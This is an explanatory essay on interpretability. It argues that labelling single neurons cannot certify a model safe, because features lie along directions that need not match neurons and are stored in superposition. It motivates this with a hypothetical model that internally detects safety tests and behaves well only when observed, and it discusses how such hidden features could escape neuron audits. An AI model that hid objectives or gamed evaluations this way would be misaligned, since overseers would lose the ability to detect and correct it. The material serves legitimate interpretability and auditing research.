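# Why inspecting single neurons can fail as an audit of a neural network

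## Neurons, directions and the argument against inspecting neurons one by one

Neuron-level inspection means auditing a neural network one neuron at a time. A network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. The auditor finds out which inputs make a neuron produce a large number, writes a short label for it, and checks the finished labels for anything alarming. Suppose an auditor has an accurate label for every neuron in a language model, and the developer asks whether the model carries a dangerous feature, such as an internal signal that the current conversation is a safety test. That signal would let the model behave well only when observed. No label mentions such a signal. Whether the auditor can answer "no" depends on how the network stores the properties it computes.

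Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They found a growing demand for reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They argue that behavioural testing cannot supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described the alternative in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or to seek power. A complete set of neuron labels would be the most direct form of such a scan.

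### Activation vectors and feature directions

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. If a layer's three neurons produce 3, 0 and 3, its activation vector is (3, 0, 3), a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. These axes form the neuron basis.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) decided not to limit the word to properties that people can understand, since a network may well discover something for which nobody yet has a concept. They think of each feature as having a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural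 Networks*, write this as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where h is the activation vector, each f is a feature's value and each w is its direction.

In the three-neuron layer, let "this text is French" have the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and "this text is a question" the direction (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). Both directions have length one, and they stand at right angles to each other. On a French question that gives each feature the value 3, the first contributes (2, 2, 1) and the second (1, −2, 2), and the sum is (3, 0, 3). To read back how strongly the layer represents French, one multiplies the activation vector by the French direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results. This operation is the dot product:

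3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3

The result is exact because the two directions are perpendicular. Someone who looked only at the second neuron would see a value of 0, even though the French direction has as large a component along that neuron as along the first. The value is 0 because the question feature cancels the French feature there.

In a language model the word "neuron" has a narrower meaning. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that read from, and add to, a running sum called the residual stream. Some of these blocks are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, and the neurons are the coordinates of the activations inside an MLP block. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the formula for one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta:

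activation = SiLU(a · z) × (b · z)

Here z is the residual stream just before the block, and a and b are two lists of the neuron's weights. SiLU is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. The network applies this curve to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

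The residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. An engineer could apply a reversible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically. There is therefore little point in asking what a single coordinate of an embedding means. It is reasonable to ask this about an MLP neuron, because MLP layers have a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

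### How an auditor labels and removes neurons

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced automatic labelling at scale. GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. According to the 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, later work has widely adopted and extended the approach. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a version of it on all 458,752 MLP neurons of the Llama model.

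The labelling method first ran the model on a large corpus of chats and web text and kept the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. Neurons in this model can also take negative values, so the method collected the excerpts with the most negative activations separately and labelled both signs. A second language model then received 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongly activating words marked, and proposed descriptions. To choose among 25 candidates, the method had a third model use each description alone to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For one neuron in the last layer, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86. On average, the automatic labels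 scored 0.61 and human ones 0.55. At about 4.6 cents per neuron, labelling the whole model would cost roughly $21,000.

Once the neurons are labelled, the auditor searches the labels for suspicious entries and switches off the flagged neurons, usually by setting their activations to zero. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) had already used labels in both ways on image models. Its labelling procedure, MILAN, identified neurons sensitive to human faces even where the dataset's makers had tried to obscure faces. In a separate experiment, deleting neurons that responded to written text made an image classifier more robust, because text in the pictures had been a misleading cue.

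An audit that inspects neurons one by one needs coverage, specificity and control. Coverage means that the inspection misses no relevant feature. Specificity means that each neuron responds only to what its label describes. Control means that switching off a flagged neuron removes the feature from the model's computation.

The early labels did badly on specificity and control. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations, all with scores of at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test inputs that their labels described, and the labels fitted only half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. A label can score well despite such errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed its score from ten excerpts, five with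 top activations and five chosen at random. "2001" would rarely appear in the random five, so the error in the label would rarely lower the score.

To test whether a neuron controlled the model's output, the researchers used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's value with its value from a run with a different year, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the concepts in the neurons' labels influenced the output through those neurons.

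Better descriptions can fix some of these problems. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents, one of which splits a neuron's description into separate activation conditions, so that a neuron with several triggers isn't described by one vague phrase. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations well below the top of a neuron's range, and they planned to extend their descriptions to cover these. Such improvements make labels more specific, but they don't solve the problem of coverage, because even a perfect label for every neuron would describe only neurons, and the auditor was asking about features.

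### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on neuron labels can be set out as follows.

1. Feature directions carry the properties that the audit is looking for.
2. Some of these directions are not neuron axes.
3. There are more of these directions than neurons, so no change of axes gives each feature an axis of its own.
4. Inspecting one neuron reveals a feature only as far as that neuron's activation tracks it.
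5. A finding of safety requires that the audit missed no relevant feature.

Therefore a complete set of neuron labels cannot support a finding of safety.

Premise 1 is a form of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues offer a practical reason to believe it, which is that a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to extract, and they consider such storage possible but generally inefficient. If a dangerous property were stored that way, neuron labels would be hardly any better for detecting it, though the argument would need different wording.

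Premise 2 rests largely on what researchers saw when they examined individual neurons. Amodei recalls that some neurons in Anthropic's early language models were immediately readable, but "the vast majority were an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the usual reading of such observations. He estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *I Can See Everything*, 2026).

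Premise 2 is enough to make the audit fail, even without premise 3. In the French example above, three neurons hold only two features, yet the second neuron still reads zero on a French question. The activation vector contains all the information, since the dot product recovered it, but the auditor loses it by looking at the coordinates separately. The conclusion also requires at least one of the misaligned features to be relevant to safety. The auditor cannot check this from the labels, because the question is whether there is such a feature that no label names.

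Premise 3 means that no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis. If premise 2 were the only problem, the auditor could find such a rotation, though this might be laborious, and label the new coordinates instead of the neurons. Those labels would cover every feature. But a layer of three neurons has only three axes, so four features cannot each have their own, however the axes are turned. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in a way that still allows their values to be read, is called superposition. Premises 2 and 3 are both empirical claims about trained networks, and either could be true of one model and false of another.

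Premise 4 is nearly true by definition, and it still allows neuron labels to be useful. If one neuron closely tracks a dangerous feature, an auditor may find the feature by reading that neuron's label. Premise 5 creates the problem for audits that find nothing dangerous.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) separates existential claims from universal ones in audits of seven language models. The claim that a model largely stops refusing harmful requests once some direction is deleted from its activations is existential, so one successful direction proves it. Other claims concern attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The claim that no smaller set of heads suffices for a task is universal, so it must hold for every smaller set. Checking all single heads of a model took about a thousand interventions, and checking all pairs took between 100,000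 and 300,000. All 118 universal claims passed. The checks were finite because anyone can count a model's heads, but nobody has a corresponding list of its features.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the ability to enumerate all of a model's features would be a promising tool for showing that it will never deliberately deceive. In a network with one feature per neuron, going through the neurons one by one would enumerate the features, so neuron-level inspection would be sound. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that even much better tools would give high confidence that a model contains no machinery for deception. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he questions how researchers who found no such machinery could know they hadn't just missed it.

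### A scale for claims about a feature

The tools that might replace neuron labels produce results of very different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, which can be used to compare these results. They define a decoder as any rule for reading a feature's value from the activations.

| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations. |
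| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated error. |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature direction itself, apart from its sign and scale. |
| L4, functional substitution | The rest of the model behaves as before when the method's reconstruction replaces the activations. |
| L5, causal deployment | Removing or strengthening the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
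| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts what the network would do in hypothetical cases that played no part in building it. |

The scale therefore runs from "present in the activations" to "explains the computation", but a result at one level does not establish the others. A decoder may read a feature's value accurately while the underlying direction remains unknown, which satisfies L2 but not L3. A substitute for a layer may preserve the model's behaviour through a different computation, which satisfies L4 but not L6.

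Neuron labels rank low on this scale. A label that predicts when a neuron fires supports L1 for the property it describes. It also supports L2 if the prediction is accurate enough in both directions, but Huang and colleagues found that it often was not. They also tested for L5 by copying a neuron's value between prompts. The scale does not measure coverage. Each level grades a claim about a feature that somebody has already singled out, so a method could reach L6 for a thousand features without giving the auditor any reason to think there were no others.

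## Features that do not line up with neurons

Neuron labels can fail even in a layer with just two neurons and two features. Suppose the layer stores feature A, "this text is French", along (0.71, 0.71) and feature B, "this text is a contract", along (0.71, −0.71). The number 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded, so both directions have length one. They are also at right angles, and the layer has as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Instead, the feature directions are the neuron axes turned by 45 degrees.

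| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot product with A | Dot product with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French novel | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| English contract | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| French contract | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is 0.71 for both a French novel and an English contract, so an auditor cannot tell from its value which feature is present. Neuron 2 has opposite signs for those two texts, so an auditor who labels positive and negative activations separately would label one sign "French" and the other "contract". But neuron 2 is 0 for both a French contract, which has both features, and an English novel, which has neither. The two neurons together separate the features exactly, since the dot products in the last two columns are correct in every row.

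Switching neurons off also fails to remove A without affecting B. A French novel produces (0.71, 0.71), and setting neuron 1 to zero leaves (0, 0.71). The dot product with A is now 0.5, so half of the French signal remains. The dot product with B is −0.5, but it should be 0 because the text is not a contract. Any later layer that uses B receives this wrong value. Switching off both neurons removes A, but also B. Someone who knew the direction of A could subtract A's contribution instead. For a French contract, this turns (1.41, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which is exactly B.

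### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, as neuron 1 does, is polysemantic. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show that this property depends on the choice of axes. If the auditor measures the activations along A and B instead of along the neurons, each coordinate responds to one feature, and no information has changed. Superposition does not depend on the choice of rotated axes, because a rotation preserves the dot product between any two feature directions and therefore any overlap between them. The dot product of A and B is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so this layer has no superposition, even though it has a polysemantic neuron.

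*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) describes three ways a network could have polysemantic neurons without storing more features than it has dimensions.

Features can be perpendicular to one another and still not line up with individual neurons, as in the French contract layer. Chan gives several reasons why training might produce this arrangement. Training often stops at a solution that works well but isn't the best one, and if two features rarely occur together, confusing them when they do does little harm to the network's performance. He trained small networks on tasks whose ideal solution has one feature per neuron, and they remained polysemantic even when they were wide enough to reach zero error. Two features that usually occur together may also share a neuron, although Chan doubts that this explains neurons that respond to plainly unrelated things.

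The computation itself may also require a mixture. Chan's example is a network that multiplies two numbers, using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The network's neurons apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These neurons can approximate the squares of x + y and x − y with straight line segments, so the network learns neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that these neurons respond to both, and may call them polysemantic. Treating x + y and x − y as the real features, instead of x and y, is reasonable but doesn't help an auditor asking about x.

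**Features stored nonlinearly.** If a network doesn't store a property along a fixed direction, a neuron's responses to that property may look jumbled. Chan cites an experiment in which scaling up the activations of one layer in an image classifier, without changing their direction, changed the predicted label from "cougar" to "fire screen". He still thinks directions may explain the vast majority of network behaviour, given how well linear methods read and steer it.

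A network can in principle memorise answers without learning features. It would work like a lookup table, extracting the binary digits of its input and retrieving a stored answer, and its neurons would respond to arbitrary collections of inputs. The known constructions often need extremely large or small weights, and Chan thinks they are probably too contrived for training to find.

Chan had not shown any of these other causes of polysemanticity in a real model, and he expected superposition to cause a substantial part of the polysemanticity observed. The cause still affects what an auditor should do about a polysemantic neuron, because labelling rotated axes instead of neurons can work only without superposition.

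### What pulls features towards neurons

In a layer that only multiplied and added, rotating the features by 45 degrees would not limit what the network could compute, because the next layer's weights could rotate them back. This changes if the layer applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each neuron separately. Suppose the network needs the positive part of each feature, and feature A is −1 while feature B is 1. If each feature has its own neuron, the input to ReLU is (−1, 1) and the output is (0, 1), which is correct. If the features are rotated, the input is (0, −1.41) and the output is (0, 0), so the value of B is lost and no later rotation can recover it.

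An MLP block applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so aligning features with neurons is useful when the nonlinearity must act on each feature alone. This is why the block's activations have a privileged basis.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, study why artificial networks resemble brains. They consider two networks where a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's layer into the other's, both before and after a nonlinearity. They prove that each neuron the task uses in one network then has its own counterpart in the other, identical except for scale. With ReLU, a neuron counts as used if the task drives its input across zero and the next layer reads its output. The proof relies on the kink in ReLU at zero, which the linear map cannot erase or move to a mixture of neurons. The guaranteed share of matched neurons is the number the task requires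 divided by the width of the layer, so if a task needs at least 60 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60% must match.

The theorem explains why neuron axes are not arbitrary, but that does not make them easy to interpret. In the multiplication network, the axes for x + y and x − y confused the researcher, even though every efficient solution to the task may have to use them.

There is also experimental evidence that the activation function pulls representations toward particular directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) isolated the activation function from other possible causes and rotated the directions it singles out, so that they seldom coincided with the coordinate axes. The representations aligned with the rotated directions. The follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), describes this alignment as a tendency, so some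 features may still lie between the axes.

### Coordinates that are not neurons

All of this holds only where the network applies the nonlinearity. A matrix then mixes the MLP block's activations into its output, which is added to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the activations, but not the outputs, have a privileged basis, and that earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features used output coordinates.

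An auditor can easily mistake the coordinates of an MLP block's output for its neurons, since both are lists of numbers from the block. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons either. The stream has no privileged basis, so a rotation that left the model's behaviour unchanged would make every label on its coordinates wrong. An auditor who examines these coordinates has not inspected the neurons, even if the coordinates are readable. If they are unreadable, that is no evidence that the neurons are too.

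In trained models, however, a few coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation.

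The researchers then trained models with random rotations built into every step that read from or wrote to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the original, and the outliers vanished from the stream, so the network did not need them. The researchers tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes specially. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since small language models trained with plain gradient descent did not develop such outliers. An auditor should therefore be slow to treat an outlier coordinate as a unit of the model's computation.

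### Early experiments on random directions

Researchers disagreed about whether single neurons in image classifiers were especially meaningful long before anyone labelled neurons in language models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit and looked for what they had in common, then did the same for random mixtures of units, or random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. The random directions seemed just as meaningful as the units, both in this network and in the larger image classifier AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than individual units, carried the meaning.

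In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this claim with a stricter measure. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, wood or the colour red. For each unit, they selected the image locations with the top 0.5% of its activations. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between these locations and the concept's marked regions was more than 4% of their combined area. They then randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer of AlexNet and counted again. The full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts matched by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could have undone it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on two further versions of AlexNet and again found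 far fewer matches.

Both findings can be right, because the two groups tested directions differently. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the few most activating images looked alike, and they noted that this did not explain the network's behaviour on other inputs. Bau and colleagues required a match with a named concept across a whole dataset. Neuron 1 in the French contract layer would pass the first test and could easily fail the second. Its most activating texts are all French contracts, which look coherent together, but it also fires on French novels and English contracts, so it does not reliably detect either French or contracts.

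*Network Dissection* is good evidence that training pulls features towards neurons, at least in image models, but weaker evidence that the features end up aligned with them. A 4% overlap is a low threshold for calling a unit a detector, and a random rotation is a weak comparison because it wasn't chosen to fit the features. In a separate check on the same layer, human raters agreed with an earlier interpretation for 194 of the 256 units. That is an impressive share, but it leaves 62 units without an agreed meaning, and neuron labels are inadequate for an audit if even some of the relevant features lie off the neuron axes.

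### Features that fill a plane

The argument's first premise is that feature directions carry the properties an audit looks for, but some properties may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently, because it could be split into two separate features.

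Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order, and do the same for the months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved a day's representation to another day's place on the circle and checked the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

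In the best case for neuron labels, the plane of the weekday circle lines up exactly with two neurons. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further on, which puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first neuron peaks on Monday and would probably get the label "Monday", but it has the same value on Tuesday and Sunday. Setting the second neuron to zero makes those two days identical and leaves Monday unchanged.

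The objection changes the wording of the first premise and makes neuron-level inspection harder, because a feature that needs a plane cannot line up with a single neuron's axis.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute how much of the circle the model uses. When they moved the representation of a day along the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each weekday but changed rapidly in between. Moving halfway towards the next day altered the model's predicted time of day by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle altered it by one to two hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. On that reading, seven yes-or-no features could replace the single circular feature, but seven directions in one plane must overlap, so a neuron would still respond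 to several days.

Groups of neurons can be more informative than single ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how the same Llama model works out which month is six months after August. The model stores the months in a circle, but it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. The addition relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP block, and the model uses the same 28 for weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons form clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum on a circle with its own period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron in the period-10 cluster responds in much the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so an auditor could not tell from its label alone which month the model is about to name.

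## More features than neurons

In the French contract layer, an auditor could label rotated axes instead of neurons, but this fails if premise 3 is true and a layer has more features than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which few features are active on any one input, a layer has many more neurons than active features, it stores many more features than it has neurons, and those features can be active in a vastly larger number of combinations.

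### Two conditions for superposition

Shi and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if both each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, meaning that their dot product is nonzero, and a single decoder recovers every feature's value to within a stated error. They measure the error by R², which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the feature's average.

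The overlap condition rules out the French contract layer, whose directions are perpendicular. The recovery condition rules out directions so crowded that the features' values can't be recovered. But a layer can meet both conditions without having more features than neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could have two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, since their dot product is 0.6. The dot product of the activation vector with (1, −0.75) still gives the first feature's value exactly, and its dot product with (0, 1.25) gives the second's. Premise 3 therefore also requires a count showing that the recoverable features outnumber the neurons.

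The smallest layer that passes this count has one neuron and two features. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, and let them push the neuron in opposite directions:

h = f₁ − f₂

Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder for f₁ is h/2 + 0.05.

| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU reading of f₁ and f₂ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
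|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |
| Only f₁ | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 |
| Only f₂ | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active. Its mean squared error for each feature is 0.0025, and the feature's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95. The linear decoder reaches only 0.5, and it would do no better if the features were rarer, because half of the variance in h comes from f₂ and a linear function of h cannot separate that half from the half due to f₁. The two features move h to opposite sides of zero, so the ReLU decoder for f₁ outputs zero when only f₂ is active.

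An auditor who labelled the neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Choi and colleagues did, would find both features here. With two labels per neuron, the labels could cover twice as many features as there are neurons. But separate labels don't help with the last row of the table, where the neuron is at zero even though both features are active.

Three features can share two neurons in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair of directions then has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negatives into zeros, so the reading is exact. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If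 all three are equally active, the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

### Why training packs features together

These arrangements are hand-made. To find out whether training would produce them, Elhage and colleagues built a small network that squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

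h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each direction, and b adds a learned constant, or bias, to each dot product. The loss is a sum over the training inputs, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

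With five features, two dimensions and no zeros in the data, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, like f₁ and f₂ above. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Even with separate labels for positive and negative activations, two neurons allow only four labels, too few for each of the five features to have its own.

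Rarer features make sharing neurons worthwhile because sharing then adds less to the loss. Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1. The network's output for another feature j is then ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ), which should be zero. If the two directions have a negative dot product, ReLU removes the interference without adding error. If the dot product is slightly positive, a negative bias can remove the interference, but it also makes the output for feature j slightly too low when j is active. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs on which several features are active together, and these inputs are less common when features are rarer.

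Such inputs become rare much faster than the features themselves. In the one-neuron example, a network that stored only f₁ and always read f₂ as zero would have an average squared error of p, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Storing both costs 2p², because each reading is wrong when both features are active. At p = 0.5 the two costs are equal. At 0.05 they are 0.05 and 0.005, and at 0.01 they are 0.01 and 0.0002. (Guessing the average of f₂ instead of zero would barely improve the first option, to 0.0475 at p = 0.05.)

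A network without the final ReLU does not benefit from sparsity in this way. Interference causes error whenever even one feature is active, so as features become sparser, the error from sharing dimensions falls only as fast as the benefit. Elhage and colleagues found that such a network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

They also trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and making the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on these settings, the second feature was not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or took up the whole dimension, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. In the larger networks, features that mattered less to the loss were the first to share dimensions. If language models behave similarly, a feature signaling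 that the current conversation is a safety test could share dimensions with other features, since it would rarely be active in ordinary training text. But sufficiently important features get their own dimensions in the toy model, and nobody knows how much such a signal would matter to a real model's training loss.

### How much the directions must overlap

N directions of length one cannot all be perpendicular in d dimensions if N is greater than d. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap between any two of them, known as the Welch bound:

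largest overlap ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

For 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.0135, or an angle of 89.2 degrees. A particular arrangement may overlap more, but the geometry only requires features to be slightly off perpendicular. The effect on neuron labels is much larger, because at most 4,096 of the features, a quarter, can have a neuron to themselves, or half if each sign of a neuron counts separately.

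An auditor may also learn very little about the other features from a single neuron. If a feature's direction has components of equal size on all 4,096 neurons, each component is 1/64, or about 0.016. Switching the feature from 0 to 1 then changes each neuron's activation by only about 0.016, although the dot product of all the activations with the direction changes by 1.

Small overlaps can add up. If 20 features are active with value 1, and each overlaps with an inactive feature by 0.0135 in the same direction, a linear reading of the inactive feature gives 0.27 instead of zero. With 74 active features, the reading would be about 1, as if the feature were fully active. The number of features a layer can usefully store therefore depends on how many are active at once and how the decoder handles interference.

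### What different decoders can read

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A layer represents features linearly if its activation vector is a sum of feature directions. The features are linearly accessible if a dot product can recover each of them from that vector. In the one-neuron example, the features are represented linearly but are not linearly accessible.

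If at most s of N features are active at once, a layer with width proportional to s² log N is wide enough for one fixed set of dot products to read all the features accurately. Interference from s active features can be s times as large as the overlap between two features' directions, so each overlap must shrink in proportion to 1/s. With randomly arranged directions, overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, so the width has to grow with s². Garg and colleagues proved that no design can do much better. For a fixed s, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

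When many features are active, sparse optimisation can decode them from a narrower layer than a linear decoder can. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation vector. With suitable feature directions, it needs a width of only about s log(N/s), where s is the number of active features and N is the total number of features. Doubling s roughly quadruples the width a linear decoder needs, but only about doubles the width sparse optimisation needs.

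Garg and colleagues also found that adding a bias and an activation function to each linear readout does not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. Their result is for readouts that must be accurate on every input with up to s active features. It is consistent with the one-neuron example, where ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to about 0.95, because R² is an average over inputs. The ReLU decoder fails completely when both features are active, but this happens on only one input in 400.

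An auditor must choose a decoder carefully, because a linear decoder may miss a feature that the model decodes nonlinearly. A long search through feature combinations may also recover a value that the model's next layer cannot use.

### Storing features and computing with them

The residual stream can carry features from one block to the next, but the neurons of an MLP block also compute new ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more width than storing them.

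The paper's main example starts with a list of yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active. The network must output N new features, each active when two particular input features, such as "French" and "contract", are both active. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. The same architecture must work for any ordered list of N such pairs, with its weights set for that list.

The lower bound comes from counting. The same N outputs can appear in N! different orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must contain about N log N bits of information. A layer that connects d neurons to d neurons has d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, d must be at least proportional to √(N log N). The argument still holds if the network is allowed some errors. When only a few of the N features are active at once, merely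 storing which ones are active can take a width proportional to only log N.

By this bound, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features. For 4,096 neurons, that is roughly 1.4 million features, or 340 per neuron, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the bound. The bound rules out exponential numbers of features in these tasks but still allows many more features than neurons. It applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, and one specialised task may need fewer neurons.

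It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments on a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The first results looked like computation in superposition, because the network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the other 50. A later study traced the advantage to a linear mixing of the features that was in the task by accident. Without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half of the features and dropped the rest, like the baseline.

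When the researchers raised the errors to the fourth power instead, the network shared its neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. Changing the loss was enough to determine whether the network shared neurons. Language models train on another loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text.

### Evidence from trained language models

In the toy models, the experimenters chose the features and included more of them than there were dimensions. Nobody has a list of features for a trained language model, so the evidence that it has more features than dimensions is less direct.

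In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 properties from the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited how many neurons each classifier could use. If a classifier fails with one neuron but succeeds with three, the property may be spread across several neurons.

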